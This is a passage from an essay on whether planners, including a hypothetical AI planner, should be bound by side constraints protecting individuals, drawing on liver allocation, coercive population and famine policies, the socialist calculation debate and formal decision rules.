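Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues suggest that giving a liver to the wrong patient could be said to harm those who would have benefited more from it. Harm can be defined this way, but then it can't be used to decide who should get the liver, because Meredith was harmed only if she had a stronger claim than the recipient. Whether she did depends on how much weight to give to urgency, years of life and time already spent waiting.

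Once a patient has been promised a liver, the rules work more like a side constraint. Suppose a surgeon has accepted a liver for one patient, and another patient whose liver has suddenly failed then joins the list. The second patient's surgeon may ask for the liver. But if the first patient already knows about the offer, NHS Blood and Transplant tells surgeons not to withdraw it unless both surgeons agree, even though moving the liver might save the more urgent patient. The surgeons can set this rule aside without the first patient's consent, but it still gives her a claim that she did not have before she learned of the offer.

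Patients have a claim to fair treatment even when they have been promised nothing. Although respecting that claim would not have made more livers available, staff owed Meredith an honest explanation of how the score worked, and they owed every patient a ranking that worked as the NHS described.

### A better target, a floor or a right of appeal

One fix is to count more than five years, as the charities that wrote to the NHS in April 2025 requested, since more data are now available. Better data would make the total more accurate, but counting whole lifetimes would create the opposite problem, leaving older patients with little chance whenever a younger one was waiting. In the example above, the man can gain at most 12 years. The woman would therefore outrank him as long as she could expect to live less than 23 years without a transplant, even if he would die this week and she could safely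 wait.

The target also leaves out suffering. PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease often diagnosed in people in their twenties or thirties. One patient quoted in the charities' statement waited more than three years and was too ill to work by the second year. Another, who had a transplant at 27, had planned suicide. The score counts each day of such illness as a full day of survival without a transplant, which lowers the patient's priority. Counting quality of life would help such patients, but Narayanan and colleagues warn that quality adjustments can disadvantage disabled people, whose lives a formula may rate as worth less even after successful treatment.

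There are too few livers to guarantee everyone a transplant, but the NHS could instead set an individual floor, a minimum chance of a transplant for every patient. Of the adults who joined the list in 2023/24, 61 percent received a transplant within a year, so with the same supply no rule could have given everyone more than about a 61 percent chance. Guaranteeing everyone at least a 40 percent chance would leave roughly a third of the livers to allocate by score alone. Some urgent patients who now receive livers would then die, so a sensible floor would probably be lower or apply only after a long wait.

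The computer already sets aside a tenth of livers for patients with variant syndromes, so the NHS can depart from the score. This protects the group, but a particular member can still wait for years. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the NHS adjust the algorithm to achieve a chosen age distribution among recipients. This would have the same limitation.

An appeal could help someone whose circumstances the formula doesn't account for. Britain already has a national panel for exceptional requests for access to liver transplants. Hakeem, Gupta and colleagues (2026) report that it approved all 10 appeals for children, and that the appeals it declined mainly involved older patients with cancer. Of the adults who had transplants after a successful appeal, 90 percent were alive five years later, so these exceptions do not seem to have wasted livers. An appeal against a patient's place in the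 ranking would be harder to judge, because success would move her ahead of people who were not at the hearing. Krishna Menon, the president of the British Transplantation Society, similarly told BBC News that favoring one group "will inevitably disadvantage another group". That is equally true of the existing formula, so it is not a reason to keep the formula.

An official review recommended several of these remedies in 2025. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a response to a draft of the review, describes proposals for a score based on need, extra points for patients whom the score serves badly, an appeals process and a calculator that patients could use. The score would no longer count age without adjustment. The present score already depends mostly on need, so the change in how it treats age might matter more than the change in its stated purpose.

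Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead the work of implementing it. Rowe had helped write the 2023 letter about the cancer error. PSC Support welcomed the proposals but complained that some changes to the scheme that the NHS had already agreed to were still not in effect after more than five years.

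## What the cases share, where they differ and what they can prove

In each of the five cases, planners turned a broad aim for a whole population into something they could count. The table compares the cases, with separate rows for the American and Indian sterilization programs. The last column gives the likely effect of a side constraint against the main kind of force used in each program, and what would have been lost by obeying it.

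| Program | Objective | Proxy | Who reported the data | Means used on individuals | Time to correction | Would a side constraint have prevented the harm, and at what price? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great Leap Forward | Rapid growth and plenty | Tons of grain and steel | Local officials competing for favor | Seizing food, stopping people from fleeing | About 18 months after Peng's warning | Much of it; less grain for cities and export |
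| One-child policy | Higher income per person | Number of births | Local officials with birth targets | Forced abortion and sterilization, fines | About 24 years after surveys showed low fertility | The forced operations; more births, though nobody agrees how many |
| U.S. sterilization | Fewer dependent people | Diagnoses of "feeblemindedness" | Staff of institutions | Sterilization without consent | About 50 years after *Buck* | Yes; almost nothing |
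| India's Emergency | Less poverty | Number of sterilizations | Officials with quotas | Force, withheld pay and services | About nine months | Only if it also covered withheld pay and services; little |
| Smallpox eradication | An end to the disease | Cases and outbreaks | Local staff, with independent checks | Guards, roadblocks, some forced vaccination | None before the disease was gone | The raids; few lives if guards stayed, perhaps many if not |
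| Liver allocation | More years of life | Predicted days gained within five years | Hospitals, through statistical models | None; a lower place in the ranking | Over four years for cancer, over seven for age | No; somebody goes without under any rule |

### Patterns and exceptions

Bad figures did the most damage where the people who supplied them stood to gain from them. Mao drew this lesson himself in 1962, when he said that without democracy "you have no understanding of what is happening down below" (quoted in Dreze and Sen, *Hunger and Public Action*, 1989). Smallpox workers also had reasons to hide bad news, but their managers sent other people to check their reports. The liver score went wrong even though nobody lied about the figures.

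Victims often lost something that no one was counting. China's birth planners tracked the number of births, so a missing girl registered only as one birth fewer. The demographer Judith Banister estimated that infant mortality among girls rose from 38 per thousand in 1978 to 67 in 1984, while among boys it fell from 37 to 34. Dreze and Sen, who reproduce these estimates, call them speculative but also note that the reported number of girls born for each boy fell.

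India, where the victims were numerous and could vote, corrected its policy within a year, but the United States, where they were few and powerless, took half a century. China's leaders cut grain quotas much sooner than they relaxed birth limits. They could not ignore mass starvation forever, whereas very low fertility looked like success.

### Scott's four conditions

The political scientist James Scott, in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), looks for a common cause of disasters such as the Great Leap, Soviet collectivization and forced resettlement in Tanzania. He argues that the worst ones need four things:

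- a state that has simplified society enough to record and manage it from the center
- "high modernism", an uncritical faith that experts can redesign society scientifically
- an authoritarian government willing to use its full power to carry out the design
- a population too weak to resist

Scott's model example of simplification is forestry in eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony, where officials valued a forest by its timber revenue. Their accounts left out the leaves that fed cattle, the bark used for medicine, and nearly everything else villagers took from the woods. Scott does not object to such records, which a welfare state also needs. He sees danger when a government has the power to make the forest, or the village, match its records.

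The Great Leap and the one-child policy meet all four conditions. India's Emergency comes close to an experiment on the last two, because the sterilization campaign collapsed once the government had to face voters again, even though officials still believed that fewer births would reduce poverty.

That result favors a critic of Scott. *A review of Seeing Like a State in six tweets* compares his list to an explanation of wildfires that includes a committed arsonist alongside dry weather, thick brush and strong winds. The arsonist stands for authoritarian government, which the review argues Scott should have criticized first.

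The American case fits neither account well. Virginia had an elected legislature and several layers of courts. Scott might reply that 70,000 operations are not a disaster on the scale he had in mind, and he does say that high modernism can lead to reform where planners have to negotiate with organized citizens. But Carrie Buck could neither negotiate with nor resist the superintendent of the Colony, who had legal power over her body. A democracy can meet Scott's third and fourth conditions for a small group while remaining a democracy for everyone else, so the conditions describe the victims' situation better than they describe the country's constitution.

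The smallpox campaign met several of the conditions and still succeeded. It had detailed records, great confidence in science and, at times, the help of the police, but it also relied on schoolchildren and tea-shop customers to find patients. This fits the moderate lesson that *High modernism and expert knowledge* (2010) draws from Scott, which is to use local knowledge and let the people a policy affects help design it. A patient group offered such help to the designers of the liver score in 2015, when it warned them about the five-year limit, but they did not act on the warning.

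Scott's argument also applies to large companies, which he argues simplify the world as ruthlessly as states do whenever doing so is profitable. He therefore rejects the conclusion that markets should be left alone, although DeLong (1999), in *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots*, places Scott's book at the end of the Austrian economists' long campaign against central planning.

### Whether these planners were maximizing welfare

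A defender of aggregate objectives could argue that these planners weren't pursuing one. Mao wanted to overtake Britain, Song wanted a smaller population, and many local officials mainly wanted to keep their jobs. Scott agrees that planners' interests mattered as well as their faith, since huge, centrally run projects suited the people who ran them.

This is a fair objection to using the Great Leap as a test of utilitarianism, but it applies less to the other cases in the table. People who worked on smallpox and liver allocation were trying to save lives, and some of the smallpox workers still broke down doors when posting guards would have been enough. Because the workers meant well, those raids are more informative than many larger abuses.

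The philosopher Isaiah Berlin would have thought the difference between welfare and other grand aims less important than it looks. In a passage that The Open University reprints, he blamed one belief, that a final solution exists, for the slaughter of individuals "on the altars of the great historical ideals". His list of ideals includes progress and the happiness of future generations as well as the mission of a nation or race. Somebody who believes in a final solution can justify almost any sacrifice, whichever ideal they serve.

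Defenders of maximizing total welfare can more plausibly object that most of these programs probably lowered it, so they are evidence only against maximizing it badly. The famine did not make China rich, sterilizing Carrie Buck did not improve the nation's heredity, and India's campaign apparently left fertility unchanged. A planner with accurate forecasts would have rejected all three, even with no concern for rights.

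This objection is correct. The cases cannot prove that harming one person is wrong even when it raises total welfare. That claim rests on the argument from the separateness of persons, and testing it would require a case in which the harm did raise total welfare. The nearest example is smallpox, where most people would accept confining a patient to his house for a few weeks. The one program in which force may have raised total welfare therefore gives little support to an absolute ban on force.

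However, telling a planner to maximize well doesn't help much if he can't tell when he is doing it badly. Holmes, Song and Karan Singh all thought the benefits justified what they proposed.

### Deaths from doing nothing

Three of the five cases are in the table because they went badly. Nobody has compiled a list of all the programs that overrode individuals for the common good, so the table cannot show how often such programs fail. The table also leaves out governments that did too little.

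India has had no large famine since independence in 1947, which Dreze and Sen attribute partly to newspapers and opposition parties that force the government to act. But in 1986 India's death rate was 12 per thousand people, while China's was 7. In India's population of 781 million, that difference meant 3.9 million extra deaths a year. At that rate, ordinary poverty and disease in India killed more people every eight years than the Chinese famine, for which Dreze and Sen use an estimate of 29.5 million deaths. If the famine killed 45 million, the highest common estimate, reaching the same number would take between eleven and twelve years.

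The calculation multiplies one year's gap and treats all of it as avoidable, but even half the figure would be enormous. The government that caused the famine also deserves credit for much of China's advantage. Chinese life expectancy rose from the low forties to the high sixties before the market reforms of 1979, while food production per person hardly grew. Dreze and Sen attribute the gains to village clinics, "barefoot doctors" with basic training, cooperative health insurance and the public distribution of food.

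This is strong evidence for central action to raise welfare, but weak evidence against side constraints, because a government could have trained the doctors and carried out the other measures while obeying a ban on taking subsistence food. Dreze and Sen also point to the Indian state of Kerala, whose public programs achieved results comparable to China's within a democracy.

Side constraints don't help someone who is dying of neglect, so a government also needs duties to help, and officials can evade those. In the 1880s British India adopted Famine Codes, which obliged officials to organize relief once they had declared a famine. During the Bengal famine of 1943, which killed about three million people, the governor told the viceroy that he had not declared a famine because he wanted to avoid that obligation. The codes were good rules, but they let the officials who had to pay for relief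 decide whether the rules applied.

### Sacrifice for a distant future

Karl Popper, in *Utopia and Violence*, a 1947 address, tried to separate reforms like public health from schemes like the later Great Leap. He thought that planners who start from a blueprint of an ideal society will end up using force, because science cannot prove that one ideal is better than another, and so they must silence people who prefer a different one. The work also takes decades, so they must keep everyone from changing their minds along the way. China's government has since abandoned its goal of limiting births, but the women it operated on to reach that goal had already been harmed.

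Popper's advice was to "work for the elimination of concrete evils" by direct means. One of his examples was fighting epidemics, so the smallpox case fits well. Concreteness alone doesn't separate the other cases as clearly, because Karan Singh also said he was fighting poverty, which is a very concrete evil. Directness distinguishes them better. Popper suggested a guaranteed minimum income, which relieves poverty directly, whereas sterilizing a father helps the poor only if births fall, smaller families save more, and several other things go as planned. If a plan depends on five independent steps and each has an 80 percent chance of working, the whole plan has about one chance in three of working.

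He also thought that no generation should be sacrificed for later ones. If the next generation's happiness justified this one's misery, the same reasoning would justify making the next generation miserable for the one after it, and the happiness might never arrive.

Berlin thought the mistake came from a belief that he traced back to Plato, that every real question has one true answer and all the true answers fit together. He described this belief in an address printed in The New York Review of Books in 1988. He thought that genuine values conflict, so no future society could realize all of them and repay everyone who had suffered for it. He said of planners who promise an omelet that "the eggs are broken, and the habit of breaking them grows" (quoted in Maden, 2023, *Isaiah Berlin On Why the Pursuit of the Ideal is Dangerous*).

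An aggregate objective can hide such conflicts. Berlin observed in *Two Concepts of Liberty* that once people agree on ends, the remaining questions are technical and "experts or machines" can settle them. The choice to count five years of benefit from a new liver determined how much a young patient's later life would count. People disagree about that, but the choice looked like a technical decision about data.

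A careful maximizer can answer Popper and Berlin that expected value already gives less weight to a distant benefit that may never arrive. That is right in principle, but the person proposing the sacrifice usually supplies the probability. Mao said China would overtake Britain in fifteen years, and Song's group projected a century of three children per woman although the fertility rate had just halved.

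Neither philosopher defended an absolute ban on coercion. Berlin allowed that it might be justified for short-term goals in desperate enough situations. Popper said we should never balance one person's misery against another's happiness, but his rule still allows weighing one person's misery against another's, as health officials do when they confine a patient to protect his neighbors.

### Why a fallible maximizer needs firm rules

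Utilitarians have their own reason to obey rules that sometimes forbid the best act. John Stuart Mill, in *Utilitarianism* (1863), pointed out that sailors take a ready-made almanac to sea instead of calculating the stars' positions during the voyage. People have likewise had all of history to learn which kinds of act do harm, and Mill thought the rules against hurting one another mattered more to human well-being than any others. *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism* traces the idea to George Berkeley, who wrote in 1712 that we should choose rules for the good of mankind, but that "our practice must be always shaped immediately by the rule".

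The British philosopher R. M. Hare turned this into a theory with two levels, which the profile *Richard Hare* calls intuitive and critical. At the intuitive level, people follow principles such as not killing the innocent, without calculating. At the critical level, someone with enough time and information works out which principles are best to live by. In *Rules of war and moral reasoning*, Hare (1972) argued that people should teach and reinforce the general principles that have the best consequences, because this forms good character.

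Calculating case by case can go badly wrong even when the reasoner is usually right. Suppose officials propose 10,000 sacrifices, only one of which would be for the best. A reasoner who reviews them all recognizes that one, but also wrongly endorses one in 100 of the rest. She judges 99 percent of the proposals correctly, but because she endorses about 100 bad sacrifices and one good one, about 99 percent of the sacrifices she endorses are mistakes.

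In general, if p is the share of proposals that are truly best and e is the chance of endorsing a bad one, then

share of endorsements that are mistakes = e(1 − p) / [e(1 − p) + p]

The next table keeps p at one in 10,000 while the reasoner improves. The last column shows how large the gain from the good sacrifice must be, compared with the average loss from a bad one, for following her judgment to do more good than refusing every sacrifice.

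| Chance of endorsing a bad sacrifice | Endorsements that are mistakes | Gain needed, as a multiple of the average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99% | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 91% | 10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 1 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9% | 0.1 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 0.01 |

A planner who is nearly always wrong can still do good if her rare successes are valuable enough. If she expects to save a billion lives, she will think she easily meets the condition in the last column, but her estimate of the gain comes from the same reasoning that produces her mistakes. A proposal can look extraordinarily good because she has overestimated it.

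If an agent erred only once in a million judgments, a firm rule would usually prevent the right act. Hare accepted this. He described an "archangel" with superhuman knowledge and no human weaknesses, who would not need intuitive principles. He also imagined an island where slavery benefited everyone, though he thought real masters would never behave well enough for that. The forum thread *Slavery and Utilitarianism* quotes his admission that utilitarianism "is exposed to the facts". Anyone who thinks slavery wrongs the slave regardless of the facts needs a different argument, such as the separateness of persons.

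Adding reviewers prevents fewer errors when the reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. If four reviewers each approved one in 100 bad sacrifices, and their mistakes were independent, all four would approve only one in 100 million. The Colony's board, a county court, Virginia's highest court and the U.S. Supreme Court all approved Carrie Buck's sterilization. Their mistakes were far from independent, because each court relied on a record that her own lawyer had not seriously challenged. China's planners had the same problem when each level of government passed on figures from the level below.

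The result also depends on the kind of sacrifice. If one proposal in 100 is truly best, a reasoner with an error rate of one in 100 would be wrong in only about half of her endorsements. The share of proposals that are best may be higher for isolating people who have smallpox. A fallible utilitarian therefore has reason to ban seizing subsistence food or sterilizing people by force, where good exceptions are very rare, while still allowing quarantine.

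Some philosophers doubt that anyone can live on two levels, following everyday moral rules while justifying them by their results. McDonough (1992) argues in *Moral Rules, Utilitarianism and Schizophrenic Moral Education* that these rules conflict so often that people would constantly have to calculate results anyway. That is a serious problem for rules such as keeping promises and helping those in need. Prohibitions conflict much less, since an official can refrain from killing, maiming and starving people all at once. David McNaughton objected that people who regard a rule as a mere means to good results will not be firmly committed to it. Hare replied that he thought this way himself, which shows that a philosopher can live on two levels but is little evidence that an official with a quota could.

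The five cases cannot supply real values for p or e, because measuring either would require knowing what would have happened without each sacrifice, which is often impossible even afterwards. More than forty years after China's worst year of forced operations, demographers still disagree about whether the one-child policy prevented hundreds of millions of births or hardly any.

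## Whether better information would make central planning safe

China's leaders did not know how much grain the country had grown, and Song Jian projected its population from old data. A powerful AI might avoid such mistakes, which would weaken any argument for side constraints that relies on planners' ignorance. Economists have argued for a century about whether planners can overcome this ignorance.

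### The socialist calculation debate

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises opened the debate with *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (Mises, 1920). He imagined a state that owned every factory and mine and gave people coupons for consumer goods. People could swap these goods, so officials could see, for example, that one cigar was worth five cigarettes. But nobody would buy or sell a mine, so nobody could work out what one was worth. Mises thought officials could easily see that 1,000 hectoliters of wine are better than 800, but would struggle to find the cheapest way to make the wine when production has many stages and every material has other uses. In a market, a producer who cannot make a profit learns that other people have better uses for the materials. Mises thought officials without market prices would have to guess which uses were better.

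The Polish economist Oskar Lange credited Mises with pointing out the problem, but replied in 1936 that a planning board could find the prices by trial and error. The board would set a price for each input, and managers would choose the cheapest way to produce at those prices. If factories asked for more steel than there was, the board would raise the price, and if steel piled up, the board would lower it.

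In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945), Friedrich Hayek granted that planning would be a matter of logic for someone who had all the relevant facts, but he denied that anyone could have them. A shipper makes his living by knowing which steamers are about to sail half empty, and a good manager knows which machine is standing idle. Such facts change daily, and statisticians lose them when they lump together goods that differ in location or quality. Prices let people act on these facts without anyone having to collect them. If a source of tin dries up, the price of tin rises and tens of thousands of people use less of it, though hardly any of them know why.

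In "The Computer and the Market" (1967), Lange wrote that if he were answering his critics again, he would say "so what's the trouble?" and let a computer solve the equations in less than a second. He called the market a slow computing device of "the preelectronic age" that was prone to booms and slumps.

In *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, Martinelli (2024) argues that AI has reopened the debate because neither Mises nor Hayek conclusively showed that planning was impossible in principle. AI helps a planner compute a plan and gather facts, but it helps much less with getting honest reports or learning what is good for people who have not yet made up their minds.

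### Computing a plan

Lange's later method was mathematical programming. The planner chooses a quantity to maximize, such as the growth of national income, and lists the constraints. The computer then finds the best plan and calculates a shadow price for each resource, which is how much that quantity would rise with one more unit of the resource. Shadow prices allow comparisons that Mises thought impossible without a market, for example between damming a river for electricity and extending a coal mine.

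Lange admitted that some economic problems were too complex for any computer. In a foreword to Mises's essay, the former Soviet economist Yuri Maltsev recalls a colleague's joke that, with computers, a complete plan for the next year would be ready in 30,000 years. Computers are now much faster, and a planner can use approximations, since markets aren't perfect either. Computation is therefore the weakest part of the case against planning, and Hayek's argument did not depend on it.

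Shadow prices depend on what the planner maximizes. If it maximizes national income, flooding a valley costs only the income that the valley produced, and the villagers' attachment to their homes is left out. Mises conceded that market prices also omit such values. Someone calculating the profit from a waterworks cannot include the beauty of the waterfall it would spoil, except through lost tourism. In a market, though, villagers who own their land can refuse to sell it.

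Some of Mises's followers think better information would not fix central planning's main problem, the lack of property rights. In Property and Freedom Society's *Ammous debunking the AI can solve the socialist calculation problem nonsense* (2026), the economist Saifedean Ammous responds to a claim in the Financial Times that an AI with data on every transaction "would surely bury Hayek". He replies that socialism lacks property rights, not knowledge. Without owners, he argues, nobody weighs profits against losses of their own. Gmeiner (2020) describes an earlier version of this dispute. Leland Yeager believed that planning would work if planners could centralize the knowledge. Joseph Salerno answered that people without property cannot act freely, so the plan would not match what a free market produces.

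Salerno's answer identifies a protection that better computation would not replace, though it doesn't show that the plan would produce less. An owner can refuse even when the planner's calculations are correct. In this respect, property works like a side constraint, but it gives little protection to people who own nothing.

### Gathering scattered facts

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025) that AI undermines Hayek's reason for leaving decisions to people on the spot. AI can make old records searchable, study recordings of experts at work to learn skills they cannot put into words, and find patterns that no person could. Companies began centralizing decisions long before AI could do these things. In the 1980s, a program at the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies told each shop when to mix dough, which varieties to bake and when to hand out free samples.

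Their model compares a company whose headquarters owns N similar shops with one whose local managers own them. Let λ be the number of times more valuable a manager's extra effort becomes when headquarters coordinates her shop with others. Let α be the share of that effort's uncoordinated value that she could realize alone, and K the number of shops whose information headquarters can process. Central ownership is certain to produce a larger total if

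λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With 100 shops and α at one half, a headquarters that can handle only 10 shops needs coordination to make effort about 15 times as valuable. If AI lets it handle all 100, a factor of just over 1.5 is enough. Both figures assume that local knowledge can be transferred. If it can't, local ownership does better in the model, because managers who own their shops have more reason to learn what their neighbors like.

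Avi Goldfarb, an economist at the University of Toronto, replies that AI can also bring knowledge to local decision-makers. In his *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a restaurant owner uses AI to forecast demand as well as a large chain does, and so has less need of a headquarters. Goldfarb also doubts that a model of companies supports conclusions about command economies. Davidson (2024) gives a reason for that doubt in *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence*, arguing that planning inside a company works only because markets outside it supply prices. Another difference is that the manager of a cookie shop can quit if she dislikes her orders, whereas Chinese villagers in 1959 could not leave their communes.

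Critics also deny that AI can collect the most important knowledge. Thinking Machines, itself an AI company, repeats Hayek's argument in a Wall Street Journal passage quoted by DBx (2026), writing that planning fails because useful knowledge is "tacit, local, fleeting" and privately held, not because planners lack intelligence. Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning* gives the example of a bank manager who senses, from cues she could not list, that something is wrong when a business owner asks for more time to repay a loan. The essay admits that people once said the same about driving, which machines can now do, but argues that interpreting people is different in kind.

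I think this is too confident. A planner could do without the bank manager's experience if its predictions were as good as hers, and an AI could learn to make such predictions from recorded meetings and the later history of the loans. Rare cases are a more serious limit. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig concede that machine learning does worst in unusual situations, where there is little data, and with people whose tastes are unusual, though they expect the gap to shrink. But cases in which ruining somebody is truly for the best are also rare, and they differ from one another, so a system could be almost always right about ordinary matters such as bread and still be unreliable in judging when to sacrifice someone.

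Better information would have saved a great many lives in China. In Meng and colleagues' example of the famine, even the poor harvest could feed everyone, and people starve only because the planner set its quotas in advance. A planner that knew the size of the harvest in time could have fed everyone. Satellite images can now give a useful estimate before collectors arrive.

Many of the facts a planner lacks are about what people eat, whom they meet and what they intend to do. To learn these facts, the planner has to watch people or make them report on themselves, which harms them even if the planner means well. They lose their privacy, and they may give up harmless activities that could look suspicious. Surveillance also takes away people's ability to protect themselves from a mistaken planner by hiding things. In China, hungry families hid grain from collectors, and women hid pregnancies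 from birth-planning workers. Sensors that could show a well-meaning planner which families were starving could also lead collectors to the grain those families had hidden.

Surveillance can be limited, as when smallpox workers in India recorded the names only of people around an outbreak. But the economist Daron Acemoglu argues that even benign-looking centralization has drawbacks that depend on who is in control (Project Syndicate, 2023). A reader commenting on the Cosmos Institute essay adds that a state can do damage without solving Hayek's problem. With sensors and language models, it could plan far more ambitiously than states do now and still get things wrong.

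### Getting people to report truthfully

Sensors cannot directly record how much someone wants a thing, so a planner has to ask, and people may lie if their answers affect what they get. Hayek raised this problem against Lange in 1940. According to Jacek Kochanowicz's introduction to Mises's essay, Hayek asked what would stop factory managers from cheating, and thought that checking their calculations would take an enormous bureaucracy. Maltsev writes that Soviet planners set an enterprise's profit as a percentage of its costs, so it made more profit by spending more.

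False reports can mislead even a planner that aims only to do what people prefer. Suppose an AI can pay for one project in a district with three villages. It asks each village to rank four projects, gives them 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, and chooses the project with the most points. Two villages want a clinic most, then a school, a road and a bridge. The third wants the school most, then the clinic, the road and the bridge. If the third village reports its true ranking, the clinic wins. If it pretends to want the clinic least, the school wins.

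| Project | Points if all three are honest | Points if the third village ranks the clinic last |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 8 | 6 |
| School | 7 | 7 |
| Road | 3 | 4 |
| Bridge | 0 | 1 |

A more intelligent planner might seem able to find a rule that nobody could manipulate. The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that this is impossible under fairly general conditions. Their theorem covers any rule that

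- uses only people's reported rankings and picks a single outcome, without any element of chance
- accepts every possible ranking from each person
- can select at least three different outcomes, depending on the reports

If no one can ever get an outcome they prefer by misreporting under such a rule, the rule is a dictatorship. It always picks one particular person's favorite among the possible outcomes, whatever everyone else reports.

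The theorem applies however the planner turns reports into decisions, so it covers an AI whose reasoning nobody understands. It doesn't imply that lying always helps the liar or that people will often lie. To gain by lying, the third village had to know roughly how the others would vote. But if planners have capable AI, villages may have it too, and could use it to work out which lie would help them most.

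A planner can avoid the theorem only by giving up one of its conditions. If there are just two options, majority voting gives nobody a reason to lie. The same is true if people are choosing a tax rate, each prefers rates closer to their own ideal, and the planner picks the median of the ideals they report. The planner could also charge each person for the loss their report imposes on others. This can make honest reporting each person's best choice, but only if people can pay and their preferences don't change with their wealth. Picking one person at random and following her ranking also gives nobody a reason to lie, but it ignores everybody else.

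The theorem also doesn't cover cases where everyone is known to want more of the same thing, but the difficulty there is obvious without it. A village that receives grain according to its reported hunger has a reason to exaggerate. Equal shares would remove that reason but would ignore real differences in hunger. The planner can do better only by finding out for itself who is hungry, which again means watching people.

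AI could remove one source of false reports by replacing officials who have careers to protect, if its developers could make it honest. The economist Heng-fu Zou accepts in *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem* that AI strengthens the case for some kinds of planning, but argues that it does not ensure truthful reporting or settle what the planner should aim for.

### Knowing what is good for someone who has not decided

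Hayek wrote that people use resources for ends "whose relative importance only these individuals know". An AI that had read all of someone's messages might know some of her ends better than she did. But it could not know ends that she had not yet formed. Even Lange accepted that investment creates new wants, and observed that people began to want television sets because of the television industry.

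The Cosmos Institute uses the example of the Walkman, Sony's portable cassette player. Sony's surveys found no demand for a player that could not record, but co-founder Akio Morita launched it anyway in 1979. The essay concludes that more surveys could not have led Sony to the Walkman, since people came to want it partly because it existed. That may be true, but Morita had noticed people carrying large stereos to the beach, and an AI could make the same kind of guess. His guess was safe to test because anyone could decline to buy a Walkman, and if everyone had, Sony would have borne the loss. A planner could experiment just as safely if people were free to refuse.

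Planners in the historical cases often made decisions that people could not refuse or undo. Suppose that an AI predicts that 1,000 twenty-year-old women will never want children, and is right about 900 of them. If officials sterilize all 1,000, 100 will later want children they cannot have. A better model would reduce that number, but the other women could still object that officials took the decision away before they had made it themselves.

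A planner can also make its own predictions come true. Guo and colleagues cite evidence that people who grew up in China's one-child families want fewer children themselves. A planner that asked these people whether they had as many children as they wanted would rate the policy more favorably than one that had asked their parents in 1980. It could not decide whose answer to use by collecting more data, because that is a choice about what to maximize.

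### Arguments that do not depend on ignorance

As AI improves, it becomes harder to argue that a planner must obey side constraints because it cannot know the size of a harvest or the best use of a coal mine. The argument that fallible planners need firm rules also weakens, because a planner that mistakenly endorses fewer sacrifices benefits less from a rule against all of them. This argument should weaken more slowly for sacrifices than for ordinary decisions, because sacrifices are rare and AI is least reliable in rare cases. The argument from distorted reports weakens where the planner can check the facts independently, but not where it must rely on what people tell it.

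Better information may strengthen the argument about uncorrected mistakes. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that centralizing economic decisions can also concentrate political power, especially when the same companies control what people read. A planner with better information would make fewer mistakes, but the people it harmed might find it harder to publicize those mistakes or remove the planner from power.

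The argument from the separateness of persons does not depend on what the planner knows. Suppose drought cuts the harvest in the famine example to 150 tons in one region and 100 in the other. The regions and the city still need 100 tons each, so the country is 50 tons short, and some people will starve under any plan. Under a rule against taking subsistence food, the planner could take 50 tons from the first region and nothing from the second, and the city would bear the shortage. If the planner took 100 tons, the villages would bear it. About the same number of people would die either way, so a planner that counted only lives would have no preference, but one that also counted steel would feed the city. It would take the villages' food knowing that they had no more grain hidden, whereas a collector in 1959 could tell himself that they did.

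## How a side constraint works as a decision rule

A planner that knows who will starve can still obey a rule against taking people's food. But to build such a rule into an AI system, a designer has to specify what the rule limits and how likely a violation must be before the rule applies.

### Limits on losses and bans on acts

An individual floor lets the system maximize total welfare as long as nobody loses more than a set amount, d:

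maximize W = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ, with uᵢ ≥ bᵢ − d for every person i

Here bᵢ is the welfare person i would have if the system did nothing. If d is 30, a planner can take 30 points of welfare from someone who has 80 to help five people who have 20 each, but it cannot lower her welfare to 10.

In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), the computer scientist Bill Hibbard suggested a version of this for privately owned AI. He imagined a system that learns a model of every human being and uses each model to rate possible futures from 0 to 1. A system built for everyone would maximize the average rating, with extra weight on low ratings. A system owned by a few people might count only their ratings, so Hibbard proposed prohibiting any action that lowered anyone else's rating too much. The ratings would reflect people's present values, because otherwise the system could injure someone and then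 alter him so that he did not mind.

Because outcomes are uncertain, the designer must also decide whether the floor applies to expected losses or to every possible loss. If it applies to expected losses and d is 8, the system may take a 10 percent risk of killing someone whose welfare is 80, because the expected loss is 8. If it applies to every possible loss, the system can hardly act. If the floor resets with each decision, the system can take 8 points from the same person repeatedly.

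A ban on certain acts is a side constraint of the kind Nozick described. To follow it, the system only has to recognize a forbidden act, such as killing someone or operating on a person who refuses, whereas a welfare floor requires it to forecast the welfare of everyone affected. A floor would also let officials vaccinate a man by force if the vaccine left him better off, but a ban on forced treatment would not.

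### Acts that might kill

Almost every act has some chance of killing someone. *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (Bajgar and Horenovsky, 2022) illustrates how much risk people tolerate with American road deaths, which came to about one for every 7,400 registered vehicles in 2018. A rule against taking any risk of killing would forbid driving to the supermarket, while a rule against only acts certain to kill would allow Russian roulette.

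The philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith turned this into an objection to absolute moral rules in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006). In their example, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save them is to shoot him. Shooting him defends the ten against a murderer if he is doing it on purpose, but kills an innocent man if he doesn't know they are there.

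One answer is to allow the shot when the shooter is sure enough of the skier's guilt, say 95 percent sure. Jackson and Smith objected that such a threshold gives inconsistent advice. Suppose two skiers threaten two groups, and the shooter is 96 percent sure that each is guilty. Considered separately, she may shoot either skier. But if the two cases are independent, the chance that both are guilty is only about 92 percent, so she may not shoot both.

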